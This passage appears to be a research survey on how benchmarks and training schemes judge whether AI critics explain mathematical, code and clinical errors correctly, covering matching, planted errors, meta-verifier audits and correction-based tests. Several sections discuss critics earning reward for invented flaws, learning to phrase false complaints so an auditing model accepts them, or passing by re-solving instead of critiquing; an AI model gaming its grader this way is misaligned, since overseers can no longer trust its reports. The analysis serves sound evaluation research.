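The single grade also combines location and explanation, which MR-GSM8K scores separately. A score of 0.5 could mean that the critic chose the wrong step, that it chose the right step for the wrong reason, or that it made a good point along with several false ones. A single grade makes sense if the goal is to judge the analysis as a whole, but the published scores don't show how often critics choose the right step for the wrong reason. That would require separate results for location and explanation. The grader in VerifierBench also has to work out from the critic's text which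 steps it is objecting to, whereas in MR-GSM8K a program checks the step number.

The hardest problem for any matching scheme is a critic that is right about something the reference omits. If the expert overlooked a real error before the fatal one and a critic found it, the grader, which is instructed not to investigate, would count the finding as a false alarm. Kong and colleagues make an exception for claims about later steps, where the expert may have stopped recording errors. The grader can't count those claims as false merely because the annotation doesn't mention them. Expert oversights will matter more as critics improve, since a larger share of critics' disagreements with the reference will come from errors in the reference.

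### Planted errors

Nobody has to diagnose a planted error to write the reference. Zeng and colleagues used planted errors to produce training data for critics because writing enough explanations by hand would have taken too much work.

GPT-4 received a grade-school problem and its correct solution. It chose a step at random and invented a mistake a student might make, such as a miscalculation or the wrong formula. It then rewrote the solution so that the later steps followed from the mistake, without hinting that it was deliberate. Finally, it analysed the flawed solution as if seeing it for the first time and wrote a summary of the error, which served as the reference explanation.

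When experts checked a sample of this material, over 90% was accurate. GPT-4 scored only a little over 40% when it had to diagnose the flawed solutions in the benchmark itself. The gap makes sense because writing this material is much easier. GPT-4 was given the correct solution and had chosen the error, so it only had to introduce that error and describe it.

Sometimes GPT-4 failed to introduce an error at all. In one case, it replaced the fraction 8/3 with 2 and 2/3 and called this an error, although the two are equal, so its explanation described a mistake that did not exist. If a benchmark used this example, a critic that rightly accepted the step would lose marks, while one that invented a complaint about mixed numbers would be marked correct because its explanation matched the reference.

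A program could catch some of these cases by checking whether the final answer had changed. If GPT-4 had merely rewritten 8/3 and made no other mistake, the answer would still be correct. This check would also flag some real errors that don't affect the answer, so a person would have to review the flagged cases.

The set contained about 5,000 flawed solutions. If the accuracy in the sample held across the whole set, as many as 500 could have had bad references. That may be tolerable for training, where good examples can outweigh bad ones, but it would be a serious problem in a benchmark, where an error rate of several percent could be larger than the difference between two critics.

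Planted errors may also differ from the ones critics meet in practice. GPT-4 was told to introduce mistakes that students commonly make into otherwise sound solutions. The errors in MR-GSM8K are MetaMath-7B's own, and a solution may contain several unrelated mistakes or a step that makes no sense. Zeng and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the planted errors, about 4,000 correct solutions and the ordinary grade-school training problems. It correctly explained only 6.3% of the errors in MR-GSM8K. They didn't train a comparison model on natural errors, so it's unclear how much of this poor result came from the planted errors and how much from the model's limits.

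## The view that a second model should audit the explanation

Someone must work out what is wrong with a solution before writing a reference explanation for it. During training, a model produces new proofs faster than experts can read them, so most of its errors will never have a reference. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek point out that people can find flaws in a proof without seeing a correct solution. They wanted a critic that could do this too, and a second model that could check the critic's complaints against the proof.

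They built both for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The critic's score is the reward used to train the proof writer, and the writer uses the critic's criticisms to revise its proofs. If the critic invents a flaw, the writer can therefore end up changing a part of the proof that was already correct.

### Full reward for an invented flaw

Shao and colleagues first trained the critic on scores alone, with no error locations or reference explanations in the training data. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.

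The critic wrote an analysis of each proof and then gave its own score. Provided that the reply was in the right format, its reward was:

Score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

Suppose a model has to prove that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3. It factors p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1) and writes that both factors are even and one is a multiple of 4, so the product is divisible by 8. It then writes that the product is also divisible by 3. All of this is true, but the model doesn't explain the last claim. (One of p − 1, p and p + 1 must be a multiple of 3, and it can't be p.) An expert might give this proof 0.5 because of the omission.

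One critic gives the proof 0.5 and objects that neither factor is a multiple of 4 when p = 7. The factors are then 6 and 8, so the objection is false, but the critic's reward is 1 − |0.5 − 0.5| = 1. Another critic notices the real gap, the missing argument about 3, but treats it as fatal and gives the proof 0. Its reward is 1 − |0 − 0.5| = 0.5, half that of the critic that made up a flaw.

With only three possible scores, a critic can easily get the right one by luck. A critic that gave every proof 0.5 without reading it would always earn at least half the reward.

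### Auditing the critique

To fix this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the critic's analyses, also at 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, lists any faults it finds in the critique, and gives a rating. Its reward has the same form as the critic's and increases as its rating gets closer to the mathematician's. It is not given a reference explanation.

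The rating depends mainly on the defects the critic reports. If none of them holds up, the critique gets 0, and if only some do, it gets 0.5. If they all hold up, the meta-verifier checks for smaller faults, such as a misquotation, an arithmetic slip or a score that doesn't fit the defects. Any of these lowers the rating from 1 to 0.5. It is also a smaller fault if a critic that finds a bad step says later conclusions are wrong rather than "not rigorously demonstrated", because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

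Shao and colleagues then trained the critic again, with the rating as an additional factor in its reward:

Critic's reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

The format reward is 1 for a properly formatted reply. If the meta-verifier follows its instructions, critiques of the proof about primes earn these rewards:

| The critic's analysis | Critic's score | Score reward | Rating | Product |
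|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the missing argument about 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds it, but also invents the flaw about 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only invents the flaw about 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the missing argument, but treats it as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The critic that only invented a flaw now gets no reward, whereas the matching scheme of Kong and colleagues would give it half. But the critic that missed the gap gets twice as much as the one that found it and overreacted, because Shao and colleagues tell the meta-verifier to accept any critique that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The meta-verifier also ignores everything the critic says in the proof's favour.

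This rule makes practical sense because the meta-verifier only has to check specific complaints and never has to search a proof for errors. But it also means the audit can catch invented flaws and not missed ones. The only penalty for missing an error comes from the expert's score. If the proof had deserved 0, the critic that found nothing wrong would have earned 1 − |1 − 0| = 0.

The rules are less clear about explanations that are half right, like Claude's on the gift bags, because the scale has no separate grade for a real defect with a bad analysis. The critique gets 0 if the meta-verifier counts the defect as unjustified, and 0.5 if it treats the bad analysis as a smaller fault.

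Shao and colleagues also used the audit to train the proof writer. They had found that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. So they based 76% of the writer's reward on the proof and 24% on its self-assessment, which they scored by multiplying the score reward by the meta-verifier's rating. A writer with a worthless proof receives 0.24 if it gives itself 0 and correctly explains why, but nothing if it calls the proof correct or justifies the 0 with an invented flaw.

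### Labelling proofs without people

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find and expert labelling became slower. Shao and colleagues responded by using audits to label new proofs automatically:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier audits each critique that reports a problem m times. The critique counts as valid if most of these audits confirm its findings.
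3. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1.
5. In any other case, the proof is thrown out or goes to a human expert.

The values of n, m and k aren't published, but an example with small numbers shows how the procedure works. Say n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Three critiques accept the proof, three give it 0.5 and two give it 0. Each of the five critical ones gets five audits, for a total of 25, and passes if at least three of its audits confirm it. If both critiques that gave 0 pass, the label is 0. If only one of them passes, the proof gets no automatic label, even if all three critiques that gave 0.5 pass.

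In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labels. It is attractive because one critique can easily miss a subtle error that another will catch, and the audits remove many of the false alarms that extra critiques produce.

But repetition helps only with mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. If every critique misses the same flaw, the meta-verifier has nothing to audit and the proof gets a score of 1. The next critic then learns to accept similar proofs.

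There is some evidence that models share blind spots of this kind. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments by two of the versions give it full marks. On a set of 30 hard problems, it accepted 25 proofs, but one relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. The third version also gave this proof full marks in eight further judgments, so more judgments would probably not have helped.

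Using models from other companies may not solve this either. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where human graders gave its proofs for Problems 3 and 6 one point each. Its own critics had estimated about 32, as had a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and both overestimates came entirely from those two problems. In these cases, the models were judging proofs, not auditing critiques. No critic objected to the invalid symmetry argument, so DeepSeek's procedure would have had nothing to audit. On Problems 3 and 6, the critics found fault and never unanimously accepted a proof, but they still gave the proofs more credit than the human graders did.

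### Measuring the improvement

Shao and colleagues report that the mean rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 when they added the audit to its reward. On its face, this is what they wanted, since the critic gave better reasons for its scores and still predicted experts' scores as accurately as before.

The meta-verifier that produced the ratings also supplied the reward, so the critic was trained to write analyses that this particular model would rate highly. The rating would rise if the critic stopped inventing flaws, but it would also rise if the critic learned to phrase invented flaws in a way that the meta-verifier would accept. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

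The unchanged score accuracy rules out the possibility that the critic raised its rating simply by accepting everything. A critique that reports no errors automatically passes the main test, but accepting everything would have made the critic's scores less accurate. A critic could still raise its rating by reporting one safe complaint and leaving out the doubtful ones, while giving the right score.

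Those automatic passes also make the mean hard to interpret. If 40% of the critiques found no errors and all of those got a 1, the others would have averaged 0.75 at the start and about 0.93 at the end. Misquotations and badly chosen scores also lower the ratings, so nobody can work out from them what share of critiques gave a wrong reason.

Shao and colleagues defend the audit mainly by arguing that auditing a complaint is easier than finding an error from scratch, and that models need fewer examples to learn it. They came to this view while people were labelling proofs for them using critiques the model had written. The claim is easy to believe for the proof about primes, because anyone can check whether 6 or 8 is a multiple of 4, while noticing that the proof never justifies the factor of 3 takes more attention.

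The view is less convincing when the critic complains that something is missing. The meta-verifier then has to decide whether the missing argument is routine, which may require as much understanding as writing the critique did. A specific critique makes this easier. The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) require the critic to quote the exact text it challenges, or to name the whole solution if the fault is general. If the complaint is about missing justification, the critic must identify the non-routine claim that remains unproved, and "not shown" is not enough. This gives the meta-verifier something definite to check, although it must still judge what counts as routine.

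Shao and colleagues also checked their work against experts, but they published almost no details. They write only that quality checks confirmed that the automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments". They don't give the number of proofs or experts, or the rate of agreement. The labels are scores for proofs, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the explanations were right.

Shao and colleagues also had experts grade the finished system's best proofs. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The system probably would not have done this well if its critic had constantly misled the writer, but it generated at least 64 proofs of each problem and examined each one 64 times, so it could have succeeded despite many bad critiques. Their claim most relevant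 to explanations is that when the system failed to solve a problem completely, it typically identified the real issues in its proof, but they give no count for this.

A better test would have been fairly easy to run. The researchers already had experts' ratings of critiques, so they could have set some aside and reported how often the meta-verifier's ratings matched them. They could also have asked experts to rate critiques from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

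### Audits in later systems

*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) applies the same idea to arguments and computer code as well as proofs. It is a method for training models to meet explicit written requirements. When a requirement is too complex for a simple program to check, a trained critic lists the problems with an answer, and a meta-verifier scores each problem separately. Only the problems that score above a threshold stay on the list, so the method can delete an invented flaw and keep a real one. DeepSeek's meta-verifier gives the whole critique a single rating, so it can only lower the reward for an analysis that mixes the two.

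Ball reports that critics invented problems 19% of the time without these audits and 4% of the time with them. That would be a large improvement, but Ball doesn't explain how the figures were measured. The paper gives no sample for them and doesn't say who decided which problems were real, or whether 19% is a share of the reported problems or of the critiques with at least one invented problem. If the meta-verifier did the counting, the result has the same weakness as DeepSeek's 0.96. Ball also reports that the critics' scores correlated with experts' at 0.84 to 0.87, but a critic can give an accurate score for a bad reason. The drop from 19% to 4% is therefore best treated as unproven. Ball says that audits don't eliminate invented problems, and recommends adding human review when the stakes are high.

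The audit in *ScalePRM* explicitly covers right labels with wrong reasons. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) wanted to train process reward models without human labels or known answers. One model, Qwen3-32B, judges each step of a solution, criticizes its own judgments, and merges the two into a corrected version. The prompt for the second stage lists common mistakes to look for, including a correct label with an "incorrect or incomplete mathematical explanation". The list also includes missed errors, which makes this audit broader than DeepSeek's. It is also harder, because the model has to check steps that were not flagged as wrong.

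A worked example in one of their prompts shows how hard it can be to recognize an incomplete explanation. Tim wants $60,000 in five years from an account that pays 7% a year, compounded quarterly. The solution needs 1.0175²⁰, which is about 1.41478, but uses 1.41907. The critic identifies the wrong step, gives the right number and calls the mistake a calculation error. An auditor with a calculator would pass this explanation. But 1.41907 is also the value of e^0.35, the growth factor for money compounded continuously at 7% for five years. The solver may have used the wrong kind of compounding, in which case advice to redo the arithmetic would not address the mistake. An auditor without a reference can confirm that an explanation is true much more easily than it can notice that a better one exists.

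Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues tested the models they trained on ProcessBench, which scores only the step number. They trained one kind of model to write a reason for each judgment and another to give the judgment alone:

| Source of the training data | F1, judgments only | F1, judgments with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One unaudited critique | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One audited critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the overall verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
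| Vote on the verdict, then an audit | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Auditing a single critique helped, but voting among 16 critiques helped more. Voting had an advantage in this comparison because it used more computation than an audit and a merge. Still, adding an audit after a vote on the verdict made little difference to the models that gave only judgments, and lowered the scores of those that wrote reasons. The most successful method takes a majority vote on each step, then randomly picks a critique whose labels match the result, without checking its reasons. These results don't show whether the audits reduced the number of wrong reasons, because nobody graded the reasons.

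Moshkov and colleagues give audits a smaller role. They generated 52,016 example audits using DeepSeek's instructions for the meta-verifier, including the rule about accepting critiques that report no errors. These were about an eighth of the examples they used to fine-tune one version of their model. When they trained another version by reinforcement learning, they dropped the reward for self-assessment and rewarded only the proof.

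The system doesn't use audits when solving problems either. If no proof has passed, it selects up to 16 of the best ones and sends each back for revision with up to eight critiques, none of which a meta-verifier has checked. The system still won a gold medal, so audits during the search are evidently not essential for strong results. Moshkov and colleagues didn't repeat the fine-tuning without the example audits, so we don't know whether they helped.

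## The view that an explanation should be tested by its consequences

A meta-verifier still has to read the critic's explanation and judge whether it is correct. Some researchers prefer to check something that ought to follow from the explanation. A critic that understands an error should be able to correct it, and should stop reporting it once someone else has corrected it. It should also be able to identify the type of error, and can sometimes produce an input that makes a faulty program fail. A program can check most of these results against a known answer.

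### Correcting the solution

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* adopted this kind of test after finding critics that matched ProcessBench's step labels without understanding the mistakes. In a handshake problem, a critic correctly picked step 2, but its correction gave 22 handshakes when the answer is 12. In a geometry problem with perpendicular medians, the critic correctly picked step 4, but gave conflicting feedback and missed what was wrong with the solver's use of Pythagoras' theorem. In a finite geometric series problem, it picked the right step but misunderstood the mistake and arrived at another wrong answer, 2047/2048.

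ProcessBench would have given full marks in all three cases. The paper therefore also requires a correction that reaches a valid solution, but allows the step number to be off by one. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 37.8 on ProcessBench and PRM800K, another collection of solutions with human step labels. The same model scored 45.0 after training on critiques it had written itself, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 58.9. The paper gives no scores for these critics under ProcessBench's original rule. Because requiring a correction makes the test harder and allowing a nearby step makes it easier, the scores don't show how often a critic found the step but failed to correct it.

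In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) score a critic only on its corrected solution, not on which step it identifies as wrong. They had asked graduate students to read a model's critiques of solutions to 100 problems, and 26% of the critiques had the right verdict but a poor analysis. In their benchmark, the critic reads a problem and a solution, writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and gets a point if the final answer is right. About half of the 2,093 solutions are already correct, so a critic that copied every answer would score about 50%.

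This test works well on the gift-bag problem. Neither reading of Claude's advice leads to the correct bill of $24, so the explanation fails without anyone having to judge it. But another critic could object that Christina can't buy a quarter of a bag and then round 12.25 down to 12. That critic would get $24 and pass, even though rounding has nothing to do with the mistake.

A critic can also pass by solving the problem again and ignoring the solution under review. Tang and colleagues' own results show how well this would pay, because they also had each model solve the same problems from scratch:

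| Model | Solving from scratch | Correcting a given solution |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |

Four of the six models would have scored higher by writing a fresh solution and adding a plausible criticism of the old one. This is partly because critics turned correct solutions into wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o reached the right answer only 30.5% of the time, although half the solutions it received were right.

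Tang and colleagues anticipated this shortcut and wrote instructions for a second model, Qwen2.5-32B, to catch critics that solve the problem before criticizing the solution, or that point out an error and then sidestep it. Experts reviewed 100 critiques and found that 98% followed the required format, so Tang and colleagues left this check out of the benchmark. That is weak reassurance, since a critic can work out the answer first and still write its reply in the required order. The check would also require a model to read and judge the critic's text, which scoring the correction was supposed to avoid.

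*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that the models could still reach the right answer without mentioning an error or a correction. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that the accompanying explanation is right.

### Good diagnoses and failed repairs

Scoring the correction can also penalize a sound explanation. A critic may diagnose the error correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake in the last line of the correction. If a separate solver makes the revision, it may ignore the critique. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) studied groups of models that review each other's mathematics. In one arrangement, the group neglected the available critique in 48.8% of cases that began with a wrong answer.

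*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem directly for images, using pictures that did not match their written prompts and an image editor that follows written instructions. Its benchmark records what each prompt requires and what is wrong with each picture, for example that it should have four handbags but has two. A program can turn this record into a correct instruction, such as to add two more handbags so that there are exactly four.

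A test based on repairs would have rejected most of the correct diagnoses. The editor received correct instructions for 1,324 faulty pictures from one image generator but repaired only 512, leaving 61% wrong. With a stronger image generator, 68% stayed wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a generic instruction that quoted the prompt and asked the editor to make the picture match it. This instruction contained no diagnosis, but it repaired 246 of the 1,324 pictures, slightly more than the 226 repaired by an untrained critic's instructions. It also damaged 63 correct pictures, while the critic's instructions damaged 23. Some of its repairs were probably luck, since the editor failed to repair 81 of those 246 pictures when it had the correct instruction.

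Still, repairs do reflect the quality of diagnoses over many examples. Agarwal and colleagues trained the critic on correct instructions for other pictures, which raised its rate of exact diagnoses from 33.3% to 70.8%. The editor then repaired 420 of the 1,324 pictures. It makes more sense to compare this with the 512 repaired using correct instructions, because the critic isn't responsible for what the editor can't do. But whether a single picture was repaired is weak evidence about the explanation behind it.

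This may be why corrections seem to work better as a training signal than as a grade. Over a long training run, many of the lucky and unlucky repairs should cancel out. *RefCritic* (2025) trained two critics using feedback from the revisions that their critiques produced, without any labels for individual steps. They averaged 68 and 77 on ProcessBench. But ProcessBench scores only whether a critic locates the error, so these results don't show whether the critics' reasons improved.

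### Showing the critic both versions

A second test is to give the critic the same text with and without the error. If the critic objects to both versions, it probably wasn't responding to the error.

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tried this with medical notes. The notes come in pairs that describe the same patient and differ by one sentence. For example, one note gives the cause of an infection as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, while the other correctly gives *Haemophilus influenzae*. The critic sees one note at a time. It has to quote the words that are wrong, explain its reasoning in a few sentences and say whether the note contains an error. It gets the pair right only if it flags the faulty note and clears the correct one.

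Tossing a coin for each note would get 25% of pairs right. Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. Thirteen averaged less than 25%, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, scored 28.0%. GPT-5 mini, which they tested on only one set, scored 42.3%.

Most models did worse than a coin because they strongly preferred one answer. The share of pairs a critic gets right can't exceed the share of faulty notes it flags or the share of correct notes it clears:

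Pairs right ≤ min(faulty notes flagged, correct notes cleared)

Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7.2% of the correct ones, and got 4.6% of pairs right. More conventional scores can hide this bias toward flagging. If half the notes are faulty, a critic that flags every note scores 0.67 on ordinary F1, which, unlike ProcessBench's version, does not count the correct notes a critic clears.

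Bias is only part of the explanation. If a critic's two answers were independent, its expected score would be the product of the two shares. Every model scored below this on every set of notes, at 73% of the expected score on average. A model that flagged the faulty note was therefore more likely to flag its correct twin too, which suggests that it was often reacting to something the two notes had in common.

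The quotations give a better idea of what. Zhang and Beheshti took the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes, and checked whether it had quoted the erroneous sentence from the faulty one:

| Set of notes | Quoted the erroneous sentence | Expected from a random sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MedErrBench, English | 87% | 9.3% |
| MedErrBench, Chinese | 70% | 27.7% |
| MEDEC, English | 69% | 12.6% |
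| MedRECT, Japanese | 42% | 10.1% |

A benchmark that scored only the location would count these as successes. But on the MEDEC notes, in 38% of these failed pairs on average, the model quoted the erroneous sentence from one note and the matching sentence from the other. It objected to the same part of both notes, whatever that part said. Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that models may focus on prominent medical terms, and the sentence that names the diagnosis or treatment is an obvious place to look for a mistake.

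The pairs also produce false fails. In roughly another third of the failed MEDEC pairs, the model quoted the erroneous sentence from the faulty note but something else from the correct one. It may have been right about the real error and then flagged one that didn't exist. An over-strict critic, like GPT-5.5 on Kong and colleagues' proofs, would fail many pairs this way. A fairer rule would fail the explanation only if the critic repeats its objection to the repaired sentence. A program can check this by comparing the quoted words, as Zhang and Beheshti did.

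False passes are harder to prevent. The repaired gift-bag program is the original without step 4. If Claude believed that the student should have subtracted a quarter, it should object to the repaired program too, and comparing its two verdicts would reveal the mistake. But a critic that had only noticed something odd about step 4 would accept the repaired program and pass, whatever reason it gave for rejecting the original.

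### Choosing from a list of error types

Another way to avoid judging free text is to have the critic choose the type of error from a fixed list. The critic has to say something about the cause, and a program can still score the answer.

*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors into seven types, including reasoning errors, numerical slips, gaps in knowledge and misread images. Experts labelled 50,118 solution steps in mathematics and science. They also explained the errors, but the benchmark scores critics only on whether they judge each step's correctness accurately and name the right type of error. GPT-4o judged 85.1% of the steps correctly, though a critic that approved every step would have scored about 78%. It named the right type for only 44.9% of the errors, with rates of 52.9% for reasoning errors and 9.6% for misread images. Naming an error's type is evidently harder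 than judging whether a step is correct, but the gap between 85.1% and 44.9% isn't the share of errors that GPT-4o caught for the wrong reason, because the 85.1% is measured over all steps, including the correct ones.

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a critic can identify the type of an error. Each of its 1,997 items has a picture, a question and a chain of reasoning with exactly one planted error, and the critic is told that there is an error. The four types are errors in seeing the picture, understanding the question, applying knowledge and reasoning. In one example, the solver correctly reads a triangle's base as 10 and its height as 6, then multiplies them to get an area of 60. The benchmark labels this a knowledge error because the formula should include a factor of one half.

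The best of 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, chose the right error type for 66.65% of the items, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. Knowledge errors make up 44% of the items, so a critic that always chose that type would score 44%, more than either of the Llama 4 models tested. Random guessing, which gets about 23%, is therefore too low a baseline.

Shi and colleagues also found that knowing the type of error can help a solver more than knowing its location. They gave models 200 of the original questions along with the flawed reasoning. Gemini answered 82.5% correctly, compared with 84.0% when it was also told which step was wrong and 90.5% when it was told the type of error instead. The gain was smaller for weaker models, and for Llama 4 Maverick, knowing the type raised accuracy only one point more than knowing the step. This is decent evidence that a critic should give more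 than the error's location. The type can serve as a hint, since a solver told that an error is visual has reason to look at the picture again.

An error's type is still much less specific than the reason for it. A critic could label the triangle mistake a knowledge error and then claim that the area is a third of the base times the height. The label would match even though the explanation was wrong. On the gift bags, Claude's explanation and the correct one would probably both be classed as describing reasoning errors, so the list of types wouldn't distinguish them.

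It can also separate explanations that should all pass. The solver in the triangle problem may have known the formula but carelessly left out the factor of one half, which sounds more like a reasoning error. Shi and colleagues discarded items that fitted several types, were incoherent or were mislabelled. This and a later quality check cut the initial 10,000 items to 1,997. A critic working on natural mistakes would meet many ambiguous cases like the ones they removed.

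A wrong label doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the problem. Shi and colleagues gave each of five models the original questions from 200 items whose error type it had got wrong. The models answered 71 to 75% of these questions correctly, compared with 75 to 87% for items whose error type they had got right.

### Evidence a machine can run

When the flawed work is a computer program, the critic can supply an input that makes it fail. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, built a benchmark called REFUTE from 324 incorrect programs submitted to Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The critic reads the problem and the incorrect program, then writes a short script that prints a test input. If *A* is the incorrect program and *A\** is the official solution, an input *x* succeeds when it meets the problem's constraints and

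*A*(*x*) ≠ *A\**(*x*)

Two programs can check both conditions, and the critic's written reasoning doesn't affect the score.

The best model in early 2025, o3-mini, broke 8.6% of the programs, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve about 48% of the problems itself. Even when it was shown a correct solution, it broke only 9.3%, so knowing what the program should do wasn't its main difficulty. These figures are now dated, and *CodeHacker* (2026) has since built an agent that searches for inputs that break programs, along with a new benchmark. But the gap between 8.6% and 48% still shows that solving a problem and refuting a wrong solution are different skills, so a critic can't pass REFUTE simply by solving the problem again, as it could with RealCritic.

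An input that makes a program fail proves that the program is wrong, but it doesn't prove the critic's explanation. Sinha and colleagues had another model write random test generators without seeing the incorrect programs. Within a minute, the generators broke 58 of the 403 programs tested, and the researchers removed those 58 from the benchmark. A critic could still break one of the remaining programs by luck. For example, it might attribute the error to an overflow caused by large numbers, print a large input and expose an unrelated bug.

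A critic can also understand the bug but fail to find an input that triggers it. Half of the programs had passed at least 17 of the contest's tests before failing one, so the inputs that break them can be rare. A low score on REFUTE could mean either that the critic missed the bug or that it couldn't construct such an input.

Combining this test with paired versions would remove some of the false passes. REFUTE compares the incorrect program with an official solution that may work completely differently. If researchers also had a copy of the incorrect program with only one bug fixed, they could run the critic's input on both. Different outputs would show that the input exposed that bug rather than another, though the critic could still describe the bug wrongly.

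Counterexamples also work for some mathematical errors. In the ProcessBench problem about cosines, the solver claimed that cos *θ* = cos(180° − *θ*). A critic can refute this with *θ* = 0, where the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. Anyone can confirm this counterexample with a calculator, and it shows exactly which claim is false.

The proof about the circle is much harder to test this way. Its conclusion is true and its fault is a missing argument, so no curve will refute the conclusion. The critic could instead offer a counterexample to the type of inference. The function −*x*² has only one stationary point, and that point is a maximum, so a unique stationary point need not be a minimum. A machine can check this, but someone still has to read the proof and decide whether it relies on the same inference.

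## How often critics find the right step for the wrong reason

Neither MR-GSM8K nor MR-Ben reports a wrong-reason share, the fraction of located errors that a critic explains wrongly, but both publish the two rates needed to calculate one:

Wrong-reason share = 1 − (reason accuracy / step accuracy)

The most trustworthy figures are also the oldest. For MR-GSM8K, Zeng and colleagues graded seven critics' explanations by hand, using about 1,570 flawed solutions. Three of the critics were specialized math models that located only 32 errors between them. The other four did better:

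| Critic | Errors located | Correctly explained | Calculation | Wrong-reason share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 823 | 677 | 1 − 677/823 | 18% |
| Claude 2 | 331 | 185 | 1 − 185/331 | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 179 | 73 | 1 − 73/179 | 59% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 70B | 327 | 99 | 1 − 99/327 | 70% |

These four critics located 1,660 errors in total and gave a wrong explanation for 626 of them, or 38%. That average depends heavily on which critics Zeng and colleagues tested, so the comparison between Claude 2 and the fine-tuned Llama 2 is more useful. They located almost the same number of errors and would score almost the same on a benchmark that checked only whether they found the right step, but Claude 2 correctly explained nearly twice as many.

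All of these models are long out of date, and the problems were at grade-school level. The figures show that wrong reasons were once common, but not how common they are now.

### Seven subjects

MR-Ben has harder problems and slightly newer critics. These are the averages over its seven subjects for some of the critics, which had no worked examples in their prompts:

| Critic | Step accuracy | Reason accuracy | Wrong-reason share |
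|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 41.58% | 37.95% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31.32% | 23.74% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.86% | 12.73% | 24% |
| Mistral Large | 21.29% | 15.33% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.83% | 7.43% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 20.07% | 5.43% | 73% |

For GPT-4-Turbo, the calculation is 1 − 37.95/41.58 = 0.087. For DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model built for programming, it is 1 − 5.43/20.07 = 0.729.

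GPT-4-Turbo's 9% is the least reliable number in the table because GPT-4-Turbo was also the grader. If it misunderstood an error when critiquing, it could easily misread the reference in the same way when grading. GPT-4's hand-graded share was twice as high on MR-GSM8K, where the problems are much easier.

### Lucky guesses

A critic can name the right step without having found the error. Outside coding, the average solution in MR-Ben has between 5.1 and 6.8 steps, depending on the subject. A critic that rejected every solution and picked a step at random would be right about one time in six. DeepSeek-Coder-7B named the right step for 22.7% of the errors outside coding, which is not much better. It was also poor at judging whether solutions were correct, with an average Matthews correlation of 0.07.

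Zeng and colleagues don't discuss guessing, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose that a critic understands some errors, which it locates and explains correctly, and guesses at random on the rest. Outside coding, DeepSeek-Coder-7B correctly explained 5.8% of the errors. The chance of hitting the right step at random, averaged over the six subjects, is about 17.9%, so guessing on the remaining errors would add:

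0.179 × 94.2% = 16.9%

This gives a total of 22.7%, the same as the critic's actual score. The match is probably a coincidence, because the calculation assumes that the critic rejected every flawed solution and did not favour any particular steps. But it shows that luck alone could explain nearly all the cases where this critic found the right step for the wrong reason.

Lucky guesses would also make weak critics look worse at explaining than they are. For example, two critics might each look for 100 errors in six-step solutions, correctly explaining every error they understand and guessing a step at random for the rest. The first understands 40 errors and guesses the right step for about 10 of the other 60, so 10 of its 50 correct locations, or 20%, come with a wrong reason. The second understands only four and guesses the right step for about 16 of the other 96, so its share is 16 of 20,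 or 80%.

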